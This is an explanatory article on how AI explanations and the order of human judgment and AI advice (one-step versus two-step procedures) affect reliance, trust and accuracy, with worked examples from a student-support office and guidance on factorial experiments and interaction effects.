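# How AI explanations and decision procedure jointly affect human reliance and trust

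## How people decide with AI advice, and how trust and reliance are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way with software that reads scans, and so do judges who consult a risk score before setting bail. The hope is that the person and the system will catch each other's mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on how good each is at the task. It may also depend on whether the recommendation comes with an explanation and whether the person sees the recommendation before or after forming a judgment. These two design choices might interact, because an explanation could affect someone who has already made up their mind differently from someone who has not.

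*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) uses a university's student-support office as the scenario for an experiment. An officer reviews the files of second-year students and can assign extra support to those at risk of dropping out. Each file is a table with the student's grades, exams taken and passed, family background, earlier degrees, tuition payments and debts. The AI predicts "graduate" or "dropout", and the officer decides.

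### The order of judgment and advice

In a one-step procedure, the officer sees the table and the AI's prediction on the same screen, chooses an answer, and moves on to the next student.

In a two-step procedure, the officer first sees only the table and has to choose an answer from it. The officer then sees the prediction and either confirms or changes that answer, and the second answer is the one that counts.

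The same pair often goes by other names. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call them "concurrent" and "sequential" decision-making. Radiologists distinguish concurrent reading from a "second read". The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect how well clinicians perform.

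Researchers use the two-step procedure to record what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice. Designers might also use it as a type of cognitive forcing, a feature of the procedure meant to make people think before they accept advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI comes in, and that people may anchor on their first guess, sticking to it because they have already given it.

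Two related arrangements are advice on request, where the person chooses whether to see the recommendation, and advice only on disagreement, where the person decides first and sees the system's answer only if it differs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the second, used at scale in Germany's breast-screening programme. If a radiologist reads a mammogram and finds nothing suspicious, but the AI has rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked on the image, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women in the AI-supported group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 (48%), and 204 of those examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. However, the software also tagged scans it rated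 clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so they had some information from the AI before they began.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is information about why the AI made its recommendation. The simplest kind highlights features. In the student-support example, a list shows the three facts that most influenced the prediction, and the matching table cells turn green or red. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) defines such explanations as scores or weights for how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. LIME and SHAP are popular algorithms for computing them.

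When the input is an image, the weights apply to parts of the image and are usually shown as a heat map, a layer of colour that is strongest over the parts that contributed most to the prediction. GradCAM is a well-known method of this type. The marked region in the German screening alert is similar but cruder, since it shows where the suspected problem is but not how much each part of the image contributed to the finding.

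Language models have made written reasons easy to produce. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and had GPT-5.1 supply both a verdict and a short argument for it based on the photographs and technical specifications. Prose is easier to take in than a table of weights, but it is less directly tied to the computation, since a model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues also studied explanation by example, where the person sees similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes. The officer would see two earlier students with similar records, and what happened to them.

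A confidence score such as "Dropout, 85%" indicates how likely the prediction is to be right, whereas an explanation concerns what the prediction was based on. Mishra and colleagues make the same distinction. An explanation can give the officer a specific reason to overrule the AI, for example if it highlights a missed tuition payment and the officer knows that the student's grant came late. A score gives no such reason, but if it is accurate, the officer can use it to identify which predictions deserve a second look, which feature highlights may not reveal. An experiment that adds a score and an explanation together therefore cannot show which of them changed people's decisions.

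### What people report and what they do

Reported trust is the trust people state in a questionnaire, typically by marking how far they agree with statements about the system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice, whatever the person thinks of it. Schoeffer and colleagues insist on this distinction. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system that builds up over time, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. An officer with a hundred files and one hour may follow a system they distrust, and a very self-confident officer may overrule a system they trust. Some studies call reliance "behavioural trust", which is confusing because Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI.

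Reliance can be measured in several ways. Suppose an officer reviews 100 student files using the two-step procedure, with an AI whose advice is correct for 80 students and wrong for 20.

| What the officer does | AI right (80 files) | AI wrong (20 files) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the advice; officer confirms it | 62 | 8 |
| First answer differs; officer switches to the AI's answer | 10 | 2 |
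| First answer differs; officer keeps it | 8 | 10 |

The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. Here it is 82%, because the officer agreed with the AI from the start in 70 of the 100 files and switched to its answer in another 12. The switch rate covers only files where the AI contradicts the officer's first answer. The officer switched in 12 of these 30 files, so the switch rate is 40%.

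Neither figure takes account of whether the advice was any good. Overreliance does: it is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person follows it, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Underreliance is the share of cases with right advice in which the person rejects it, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which this officer managed in 72 plus 10 files, or 82%. (That this equals the agreement rate is an accident of the numbers. It happens whenever overreliance is exactly 50%.)

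If the same officer made the same final decisions in a one-step procedure, the first two rows of the table would merge. A researcher could see that the officer's decision matched the advice in 82 files, but would not know in which of those files the officer would have made the same decision without it. The switch rate could not be calculated, because the officer would have given no first answer. Agreement, overreliance and underreliance could still be measured, so any direct comparison of the two procedures has to use those three measures, or accuracy and reported trust.

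The merged rows also show why a high agreement rate is weak evidence of reliance. Imagine a second officer whose first answers match the AI's in 82 files and who keeps their own answer in the other 18. This officer's agreement rate is also 82%, but their switch rate is zero because the advice never changed their answer. The officer and the AI often reach the same answer independently, perhaps because both look at failed exams. Spillner and colleagues call the share of first answers that already match the AI's the match rate, and a user with a high match rate can show high agreement without trusting the system at all. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the first answer and the advice coincide.

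*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a partial way round this problem in one-step experiments, comparing people who saw the advice with a control group working without AI. If 40% of unaided people contradict the AI about a particular case, and only 25% of people who saw the advice do, then the advice seems to have changed the answers of 15 of every 40 people who would have contradicted the AI, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. This estimate is a group average, so it does not identify which people changed their minds. It also assumes that the two groups would have judged the case alike without help.

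Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted their approaches into three views. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, comparing the final decision with the advice and scoring it much as above. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The measures here are how often people with a wrong first answer accept right advice (10 of 18 for the first officer) and how often people with a right first answer resist wrong advice (10 of 12). The remaining two took the "dominance" view, examining whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

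The choice of definition affects which decisions count as overreliance. In eight files the officer and the AI independently made the same mistake. The traditional view counts all eight as overreliance, although the advice changed none of those answers, while the appropriateness view leaves them out. Raees and Papangelis's own formula for overreliance divides the number of right answers that people abandoned for wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. For the officer in the table that is 2 of 30, or about 7%, compared with 50% for the same decisions under the definition above. Thirteen of the 22 studies report a measure called overreliance, and readers need to check the denominators before comparing their percentages.

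Twenty of the 22 studies used a two-step or multi-step procedure, four used a one-step procedure, and some used both. These counts probably overstate how common the two-step procedure is in the wider field, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require participants to give an answer before they see the AI's advice.

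### From reliance to accuracy

For yes/no decisions there is an exact link between these measures and the quality of the result. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the rate at which the person agrees with right advice, and o the rate of overreliance. A final decision can be correct in only two ways. Either the AI is right and the person follows it, which happens in a share p·a of cases, or the AI is wrong and the person rejects it, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − o). So:

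accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − o)

This is also why Mishra and colleagues can treat appropriate reliance and accuracy as the same quantity in a yes/no task. With three or more possible answers, the two can differ, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

The officer in the table has p = 0.8, a = 0.9 and o = 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%. Suppose the office redesigns the software to make officers more critical. Overreliance falls from 50% to 30%, but officers also become warier of good advice, and a drops to 0.8. Accuracy falls to 0.64 + 0.14, or 78%, even though overreliance is lower.

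This is because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice when p is 0.8. A one-point drop in a therefore cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in overreliance, so the ten-point drop in a would have needed a 40-point drop in overreliance to offset it. This ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, reaching nine to one at 90%.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but an office may consider some worse than others. In 100 files, the first design produces 8 rejections of right advice and 10 acceptances of wrong advice; the second produces 16 and 6. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much damage as rejecting a right one, the second design is better despite being less accurate. Readers can't work out which design is more accurate or which does less damage from a study that reports only a fall in overreliance.

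Schoeffer and colleagues' framework for this problem separates the quantity of reliance, which is the agreement rate, from its quality, which is how well people pick out the advice that deserves following. Each agreement rate has a best and a worst possible accuracy. For example, if an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and a person follows it in 70, the person's accuracy is 100% if those are exactly the 70 right ones. It is 40% if the person follows all 30 wrong recommendations and rejects 30 right ones. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad could expect 58%. The quality score runs from 0 at the worst possible accuracy to 1 at the best.

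Applied to the two designs in the student office, the framework gives the first an agreement rate of 82% and a quality score of about 0.56, and the second an agreement rate of 70% and a score of 0.70. The redesign made officers more discerning, but it also made them reject more advice overall. Because the AI was fairly good, the second effect outweighed the first.

The reverse also happens in real data. Mishra and colleagues ran a one-step experiment with 240 people and an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict on each car. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons for every verdict. The второй group followed right advice more often than the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Its accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%. Across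 all four versions of the interface, the differences on right advice were well beyond chance but those on wrong advice were not, so the lower rejection rate is less certain than the higher rate of following. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the second group judged the advice better, because they mostly just agreed with it more often. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

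### When the pair does better than either alone

That last comparison tests for complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together make fewer errors than either makes alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give this formal definition in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* and note that others call it human-AI synergy. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker test, requiring only that the final decisions beat the AI's. The officer in the table narrowly achieves complementary performance, scoring 82% with the AI, compared with 74% on the first answers and 80% for the AI alone. After the redesign, the pair scores 78%, which is better than the officer's first answers in the table but worse than the AI alone.

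Complementary performance is rare. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 106 studies in which only 30% of cases achieved it. One reason is that the AI's accuracy limits how often a person can overrule it and still improve on its results. An AI with 90% accuracy makes ten mistakes in every 100 cases. A person who overrules it 20 times or more must reject at least ten correct recommendations, which cancels any gain from correcting the ten mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general condition as an agreement rate above 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy, so above 80% in this case. Meeting this condition makes complementary performance possible, but by no means likely.

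Complementary performance can also arise by chance when there are few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven and a person follows seven of its recommendations, picked at random. They calculate an 18.3% chance that the final decisions beat the AI's. Even when it is not due to chance, complementary performance does not guarantee good decisions. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is a relative standard, so a poor judge and a poor system can meet it by being slightly less bad together than either would be alone.

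Testing for it requires knowing how well people do without the AI. The two-step procedure gives an estimate for each participant, while a one-step experiment needs a separate group who work without the AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance using the person's prior judgment, because it lets them calculate how well an ideal combination of that judgment and the AI's advice could have done.

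## Why explanations and decision procedure might affect each other

Asking people to answer before they see advice gives researchers a baseline, but it may also change how they use the advice. Psychologists encountered this problem in studies of human advisers long before they studied it with AI.

### Judging before or after advice

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, makes the decision and answers for it, while one or more advisers can only recommend. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they wanted to fill a gap between research on groups, which assumed partners with equal roles, and research on individuals, which left other people out. "Cueing" means that the judge gets the advice before settling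 on an answer, and "cognitive conflict" means that the advisers disagree. The advisers were real participants, but the judge received only their written advice.

Sah et al. (2013) list several studies in which confident advisers were more persuasive. The confidence in those studies arose naturally, and more confident advisers were often more accurate, so judges who followed them were often being sensible. Judges who had to depend on their advisers because they knew too little about the task could also become overconfident.

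*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that AI-assisted decision-making is very similar in structure to judge-advisor experiments. Many of these experiments already resembled it, because the "adviser" was only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study.

The usual sequence in these experiments is the two-step procedure. When the answer is a number, researchers measure the influence of the advice like this:

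advice taking = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that an orange has 100 calories, hears 140 and settles on 110 scores 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes how researchers applied the method to AI aids and treated the score as a behavioural measure of trust. Like the switch rate, the score requires a first answer, so researchers cannot calculate it for the one-step procedure.

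Crossing the two procedures with the presence or absence of an explanation gives four cells. The procedure and the explanation interact if the explanation has a different effect in each procedure. Suppose an explanation raises overreliance by 10 points in the one-step procedure and by 2 points in the two-step procedure. The interaction is then 2 − 10, or −8 points. A negative interaction means that the explanation raises the measure less, or lowers it more, in the two-step procedure, where people answer first. At least five mechanisms could produce an interaction, though not all in the same direction.

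### Anchoring on the advice

An officer who sees "dropout" before opening a student's file may read it as the file of a likely dropout. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes this risk for trainee teachers. Early advice can direct their attention to particular cues and so shape what they think the problem is. In one of Yan's scenarios, a student rarely volunteers in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading recommendation treats the silence as low engagement and suggests calling on students at random. A teacher who reads this recommendation first may never give the note-taking much weight.

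An explanation could make the pull stronger by drawing attention to the facts that support the advice. In the student office, the coloured cells might lead an officer to look at the failed exams and skim the rest of the table. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI's predictions, and found that feature weights disrupted how people formed their own intuitions more than similar past cases did. An explanation would disrupt this process less if the officer had already read the table and answered before seeing it.

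Anchoring therefore predicts the most overreliance in the one-step cell with an explanation, somewhat less in the one-step cell without one, and the least in the two-step cells, which should have similar levels. Underreliance should follow the reverse order, since anchoring also draws people towards correct advice. The predicted interaction is negative for overreliance and positive for underreliance. The prediction for reported trust is weaker. An AI looks competent if its advice seems to fit the file, so an explanation should raise trust more in the one-step procedure than in the two-step procedure.

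The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that 19 veterinary radiologists agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, if they gave a provisional answer first. This is consistent with anchoring. But in *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found nearly the opposite in five studies of numerical estimates. People who saw the advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had judged first. They were also more likely to evaluate the advice unfavourably and to search for additional cues.

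This "push-away" effect occurred with advice near the middle of the range of opinions, which is usually good advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that bad advice did sway the people who saw it first, and that those who judged first were more accurate overall. Both groups did better than people with no advice. People can't move slightly away from advice in a yes/no task, so the effect may not carry over to student files. If it does, people in a one-step procedure are already looking for faults in the advice, and an explanation might give them some.

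### Commitment to a first answer

Recording a first answer can also commit a person to defending it. Yan describes this as a competing pathway, in which the person revises too little even when the advice is right. The experiment measured neither this commitment nor the changes in attention that anchoring would involve, so its results can't show which occurred.

*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested how having a prior opinion affects people's use of advice. In the study, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. One group saw the food's name, gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. A "blindfolded" group saw a code letter instead of the food's name, along with six other people's estimates.

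The blindfolded students were more accurate but less confident in their answers. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food. Those who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases, while the blindfolded students adopted the first estimate on their list in only 12.3%. Averaging the six numbers would have cut the error to about 55 calories in either group.

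A follow-up with 89 new participants matters more for comparing the procedures. This time nobody recorded a first estimate, and the groups differed only in whether they knew the food. The errors were almost the same as before, at 76 and 66. People apparently form an opinion without being asked and then discount advice that is far from it. An officer in a one-step procedure can see the student's file and may do the same, in which case the two procedures differ less than they seem to. However, the calorie task favoured open-mindedness because averaging several people's guesses cancels random errors, which isn't possible with a single yes/no recommendation.

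If commitment is strong, people keep their first answer whatever the AI shows them afterwards. Both two-step cells then have lower overreliance and higher underreliance than the one-step cells, and the explanation makes little difference in the two-step procedure. If the explanation raises agreement in the one-step procedure, commitment prevents the same rise in the two-step procedure, and the interaction is again negative for overreliance and positive for underreliance. If the explanation has no effect in the one-step procedure, commitment produces no interaction. Trust should behave similarly, since people defending an answer are unlikely to be impressed by an argument against it.

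The prediction changes if people discount advice for a reason other than commitment. Treffenstädt gives two leading accounts of discounting. People believe that their own opinion is superior, or they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. An explanation does nothing about the first problem but might solve the second by supplying the adviser's reasons. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in the first decision combined with little trust in the advice, so an explanation might also help if it raises that trust. If explanations help in either of these ways, they would increase agreement most after a first answer, which is the opposite of what commitment alone predicts.

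### A standard for checking the explanation

The argument for cognitive forcing is that the same recorded answer can help, because an officer who has already worked through a file has something to compare the AI's reasons with. Suppose the officer answered "graduate" because the student had passed every exam since the winter, and the AI then predicts "dropout". If the explanation shows that the prediction rests on a missed tuition payment, the officer can decide whether that outweighs the exams.

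In Yan's protective pathway, trainee teachers who judged first had to choose both a teaching plan and a rationale for it, so they could compare the AI's plan and reasoning with their own. Most two-step experiments ask only for an answer, and a person who clicked "graduate" on a hunch has much less to compare with the AI's reasoning.

The think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues shows what such a check involves. They identified three ways people came to override the AI. Some had a strong intuition about the outcome itself. Some had intuitions about which features matter, and used them to find evidence in the explanation that discredited the prediction. Others recognised a kind of case that an AI was likely to get wrong. Only the second way requires an explanation of the prediction. It also requires the person to know something about the task, because a list of feature weights describes how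 the model reached its answer and the person has to judge whether that was a sound way to reach it.

If a first answer prepares people to make this check, the explanation should reduce overreliance mainly in the two-step procedure, and overreliance should be lowest when that procedure includes an explanation. The explanation should also reduce underreliance mainly in the two-step procedure, because good reasons can show people that their first answer was wrong. The predicted interaction between explanation and procedure is therefore negative for both outcomes. These predictions assume that people have a reasonably good standard for the check. An officer who wrongly thinks that family background is irrelevant to dropout will reject correct advice because it uses family background, and will reject it more firmly after seeing the explanation.

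People also need a reason to check an explanation, and disagreeing with the AI gives them one. In the worked example from the student office, the officer's first answer matched the AI's wrong advice in 8 of 20 files. The officer would have no reason to look closely at the explanation in those files, so overreliance will stay at 40% or more unless the explanation is obviously absurd.

People who check explanations will notice more of an AI's mistakes, but also more of the cases where its reasons were good. The explanation should therefore raise reported trust less in the two-step procedure if the AI is poor, and perhaps more if it is good. The effort of forcing might hide this difference, since people in an earlier experiment performed best with the designs they trusted least (summarised in Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During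 Decision-Making*).

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that overreliance is simply a bias. They argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between relying on the AI, doing the task alone and verifying the AI's answer. Verifying takes effort, so people do it only when it is cheaper than doing the task and worth the trouble. In a simple version of this account, a person verifies when

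(q − p) · B > c

where p is the AI's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy after verifying, B is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of the effort. If p is 0.8, q is 0.95 and a right answer earns 20 cents, verifying is worth up to 3 cents of effort. If the AI improves to 0.9, verifying is worth only 1 cent. People may therefore have good reason to check a better AI less.

This would explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In two of them, the explanations saved participants no work. In one, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In the other, they guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients with calories that they would have had to guess and add up.

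Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies where people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI:

| What the study examined | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones |
| Effort needed to follow the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow |
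| Payment for a right answer | 114 | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| Money value that people put on explanations | 76 | People valued explanations more when they were easy to follow or the task was hard |

The results support the account well for mazes, where anyone can see whether a path is blocked. But even a short explanation of a dropout prediction may take a lot of effort to verify, because an officer can check that a student missed a tuition payment but not that this will make the student drop out.

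None of the five studies varied the order of judgment and advice, but the account implies that the order could matter. In the two-step procedure, people do the task before they see the AI's answer, so by the time the explanation appears, they have already spent the effort it could have saved.

Suppose an officer will spend up to 20 seconds checking the AI, judging a file alone takes 60 seconds, and anyone can check the explanation in 10. In the one-step procedure, the officer relies on the AI without an explanation and checks it with one. In the two-step procedure, the officer judges the file either way, so the explanation adds little. Overreliance is therefore high only in the one-step procedure without an explanation. The interaction is positive because the explanation lowers overreliance less in the two-step procedure than in the one-step procedure.

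Now suppose that checking the explanation takes 40 seconds for someone new to the file but 10 for someone who has just read it. The one-step officer relies on the AI with or without an explanation. The two-step officer finds the explanation quick enough to check, so it reduces overreliance only in the two-step procedure, and the interaction is negative. The same account can predict an interaction of either sign, depending on who finds the explanation easy to check. Officers can also avoid the effort of the first step by clicking any answer to see the AI's, and if enough of them do that, the interaction disappears.

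The account is less useful for predicting the other two measures. People who simply rely on the AI never reject right advice, so checking could lead them to make a few such mistakes, but it might reduce these mistakes for an officer who had already judged the file alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust may also matter but leave it out of their account.

### Persuasion

Explanations may also make advice more convincing regardless of whether it is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, even when humans had written the explanations. Chen and colleagues mention the possible reason that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI deserves trust. Pointing to a location may be enough. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*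 (2024), a news release about an experiment with X-rays, raises the concern that physicians rely too much on AI when it indicates a specific area of interest.

Reasons can only persuade someone who would otherwise disagree with the AI, because anyone else would accept its answer without them. The two-step procedure produces open disagreement. In the student-office example, the officer rejected the AI's advice in 18 files, of which the advice was right in 8 and wrong in 10.

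If an explanation persuades the officer in half the cases in each group, underreliance falls from 10% to 5% and overreliance rises from 50% to 75%. The agreement rate rises from 82% to 91%, but accuracy falls from 82% to 81% because the officer gains four right answers and loses five.

Without an explanation, the two-step procedure should therefore produce less overreliance and more underreliance than the one-step procedure. Adding an explanation should close much of that gap, making the interaction positive for overreliance and negative for underreliance. The interaction is probably also positive for reported trust, since being contradicted is likely to annoy people less when they are given reasons. But if people in the one-step procedure silently disagree as often as the calorie experiments suggest, the explanation could change nearly as many minds there as in the two-step procedure, and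 all three interactions would be smaller.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table gives the expected sign of the interaction, which is the explanation's effect in the two-step procedure minus its effect in the one-step procedure.

| Mechanism | Overreliance | Underreliance | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Negative | Positive | Weakly negative |
| Commitment, if explanations raise agreement in the one-step procedure | Negative | Positive | Weakly negative |
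| Cognitive forcing | Negative | Negative | Depends on the AI's quality |
| Costs and benefits, if anyone can check the explanation cheaply | Positive | Unclear | No prediction |
| Costs and benefits, if checking is cheap only after judging the case | Negative | Unclear | No prediction |
| Persuasion | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Anchoring and persuasion make opposite predictions throughout, so an experiment that measures both kinds of error could distinguish them. Anchoring and commitment make the same predictions for all four cells, so distinguishing them would require another group who read the file before seeing the advice but record no answer. Reading first should be enough to weaken the explanation's effect if anchoring is responsible, but not if commitment is, because commitment should require a recorded answer.

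A negative interaction for overreliance fits four of the six rows, so it is weak evidence for cognitive forcing unless underreliance also shows a negative interaction. The agreement rate is even less informative, because forcing and persuasion both predict a positive interaction for it, although persuasion makes people worse at resisting wrong advice. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and forcing produces an interaction of −10 points on both errors, overall agreement rises by 8 points from cases where the advice is right and falls by 2 from cases where it is wrong, for a net interaction of +6.

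Several mechanisms can also operate in the same person. If, in the two-step cell with an explanation, forcing lowers overreliance by 8 points and persuasion raises it by 8, the experiment will show no interaction for overreliance. Both mechanisms would still reduce underreliance in that cell, so an interaction could appear for underreliance.

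## How a factorial experiment detects a joint effect

Measuring the interaction between explanation and procedure requires people in all four cells. In a factorial between-subjects experiment, researchers assign every participant to one of the cells at random. Suppose the student-support office runs such an experiment and finds these rates of overreliance:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
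|---|---|---|---|
| One-step procedure | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Two-step procedure | 35% | 25% | −10 points |
| Effect of asking for a first answer | −5 points | −25 points | |

The main effect of the explanation is the average of its effects in the two procedures, which here is zero. The interaction is the difference between those effects, −10 − 10 = −20 points.

The same calculation works down the columns. Asking for a first answer lowers overreliance by 5 points without an explanation and by 25 points with one, so the procedure has a main effect of −15 points. The interaction is again −25 − (−5) = −20. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions are symmetric, so if the explanation's effect depends on the procedure, the procedure's effect also depends on the explanation.

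The −20 is also the difference between the fourth cell and the value you would predict from the other three. The explanation adds 10 points in the one-step procedure, and the first answer subtracts 5 without an explanation, so the prediction for both together would be 40 + 10 − 5 = 45%. The actual figure is 25%, and an experiment that leaves out this cell can't reveal the difference.

If the office had tested explanations only in the one-step procedure, it would have concluded that they make officers more gullible, whereas testing only the two-step procedure would have led it to conclude that they make officers more careful. Each result is correct for its own procedure, but the data would not show that it fails to hold in the other. This could easily happen with real evidence, because most researchers use only one procedure. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) lists four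 earlier studies of explanations that showed the advice immediately and two that asked for a decision first.

Comparing a one-step experiment with a separate two-step experiment is a poor substitute for a factorial experiment, since the two will usually also differ in the task, the participants and the AI's accuracy. Even within one experiment, a statistically significant effect of the explanation in one procedure but not the other does not establish an interaction. Suppose the effect is 10 points in one procedure and 6 in the other, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is no evidence of an interaction.

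### What random assignment adds

Random assignment makes the four groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except what they see. Rohrer and Arslan explain that when researchers randomise both factors, they can interpret the interaction causally, meaning that switching the decision procedure would change the explanation's effect.

This no longer holds if participants chose one of the factors or brought it with them. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a stress-reduction course that seemed to help neurotic people more than others, with an interaction of 0.38. In the simulation, women were more neurotic on average and the course worked better for women. When they allowed the course's effect to differ by gender in the analysis, the interaction with neuroticism fell to −0.02. An office that let officers decide whether to open the explanation would have a similar problem, because the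 officers who open it may be more careful.

Randomised groups can also become less comparable if participants drop out at different rates. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) assigned 840 people to five groups of almost equal size. In the two groups with more demanding instructions, 85% finished, compared with 92% in the other three. Those who finished the demanding versions may therefore have been more patient or motivated than those who finished the others. A worst-case calculation showed that unequal dropout alone could not have reversed the direction of either main result.

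The two-step procedure requires twice as many answers, so impatient people may drop out. If they do so equally with and without explanations, the estimated effect of explanations within each procedure is still valid for the people who remain. But the estimated interaction is misleading, because it compares the effect on patient people in the two-step procedure with the effect on everyone in the other procedure. It could differ from zero even if the procedure changed nobody's use of explanations.

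### The regression form

Researchers usually estimate the interaction with a regression:

overreliance = b₀ + b₁·E + b₂·T + b₃·(E × T)

Here E is 1 if the officer sees an explanation and 0 if not, and T is 1 for the two-step procedure and 0 for the one-step procedure. In the one-step cell without an explanation, every term except b₀ is zero, so b₀ is 40. Adding the explanation gives b₁ = +10, and using the two-step procedure instead gives b₂ = −5. In the two-step cell with an explanation, 40 + 10 − 5 + b₃ equals 25, so b₃ is −20.

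The coefficient b₁ is the explanation's effect in the one-step procedure only. Software typically labels it "explanation", so it is easy to misread as the average effect, which is zero. If the researchers had coded the two-step procedure as 0 instead, the same data would have produced a coefficient of −10.

| How the researchers code each factor | Explanation | Procedure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
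| 0 and 1, with one-step as 0 | +10 | −5 | −20 |
| 0 and 1, with two-step as 0 | −10 | +5 | +20 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0 | −15 | −20 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | −7.5 | −5 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends the third coding for this purpose in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), because its coefficients equal the main effects and the interaction as defined above. With −1 and +1, each factor moves by two units instead of one, which halves the main-effect coefficients and divides the interaction coefficient by four.

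A reader's comment under Gelman's follow-up post of the same name (2023) describes a published case of the misreading. A study of safety leadership and learning from errors in hospitals coded small hospitals as 0 and large ones as 1. The coefficient was roughly +1 for leadership and −1 for its interaction with size, so the estimated effect of leadership was about 1 in small hospitals and about 0 (1 − 1) in large ones. The study nevertheless concluded that leadership helps staff learn from errors in general, and helps more in small hospitals.

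### Percentage points, odds and crossovers

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the effect is measured. Suppose an explanation raises overreliance from 10% to 20% in the two-step procedure and from 40% to 60% in the one-step procedure. The increase in percentage points is twice as large in the one-step procedure, but the relative increase is larger in the two-step procedure (100% versus 50%).

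Logistic regression, the standard method for yes/no outcomes, uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25 in the two-step procedure and from 0.67 to 1.5 in the one-step procedure, a factor of 2.25 in both cases, so there is no interaction on this scale.

The direction of the interaction in Rohrer and Arslan's main example depends on the scale used to measure it. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme reduces the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The reduction is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in relative terms (76% against 30%) and in the logistic regression.

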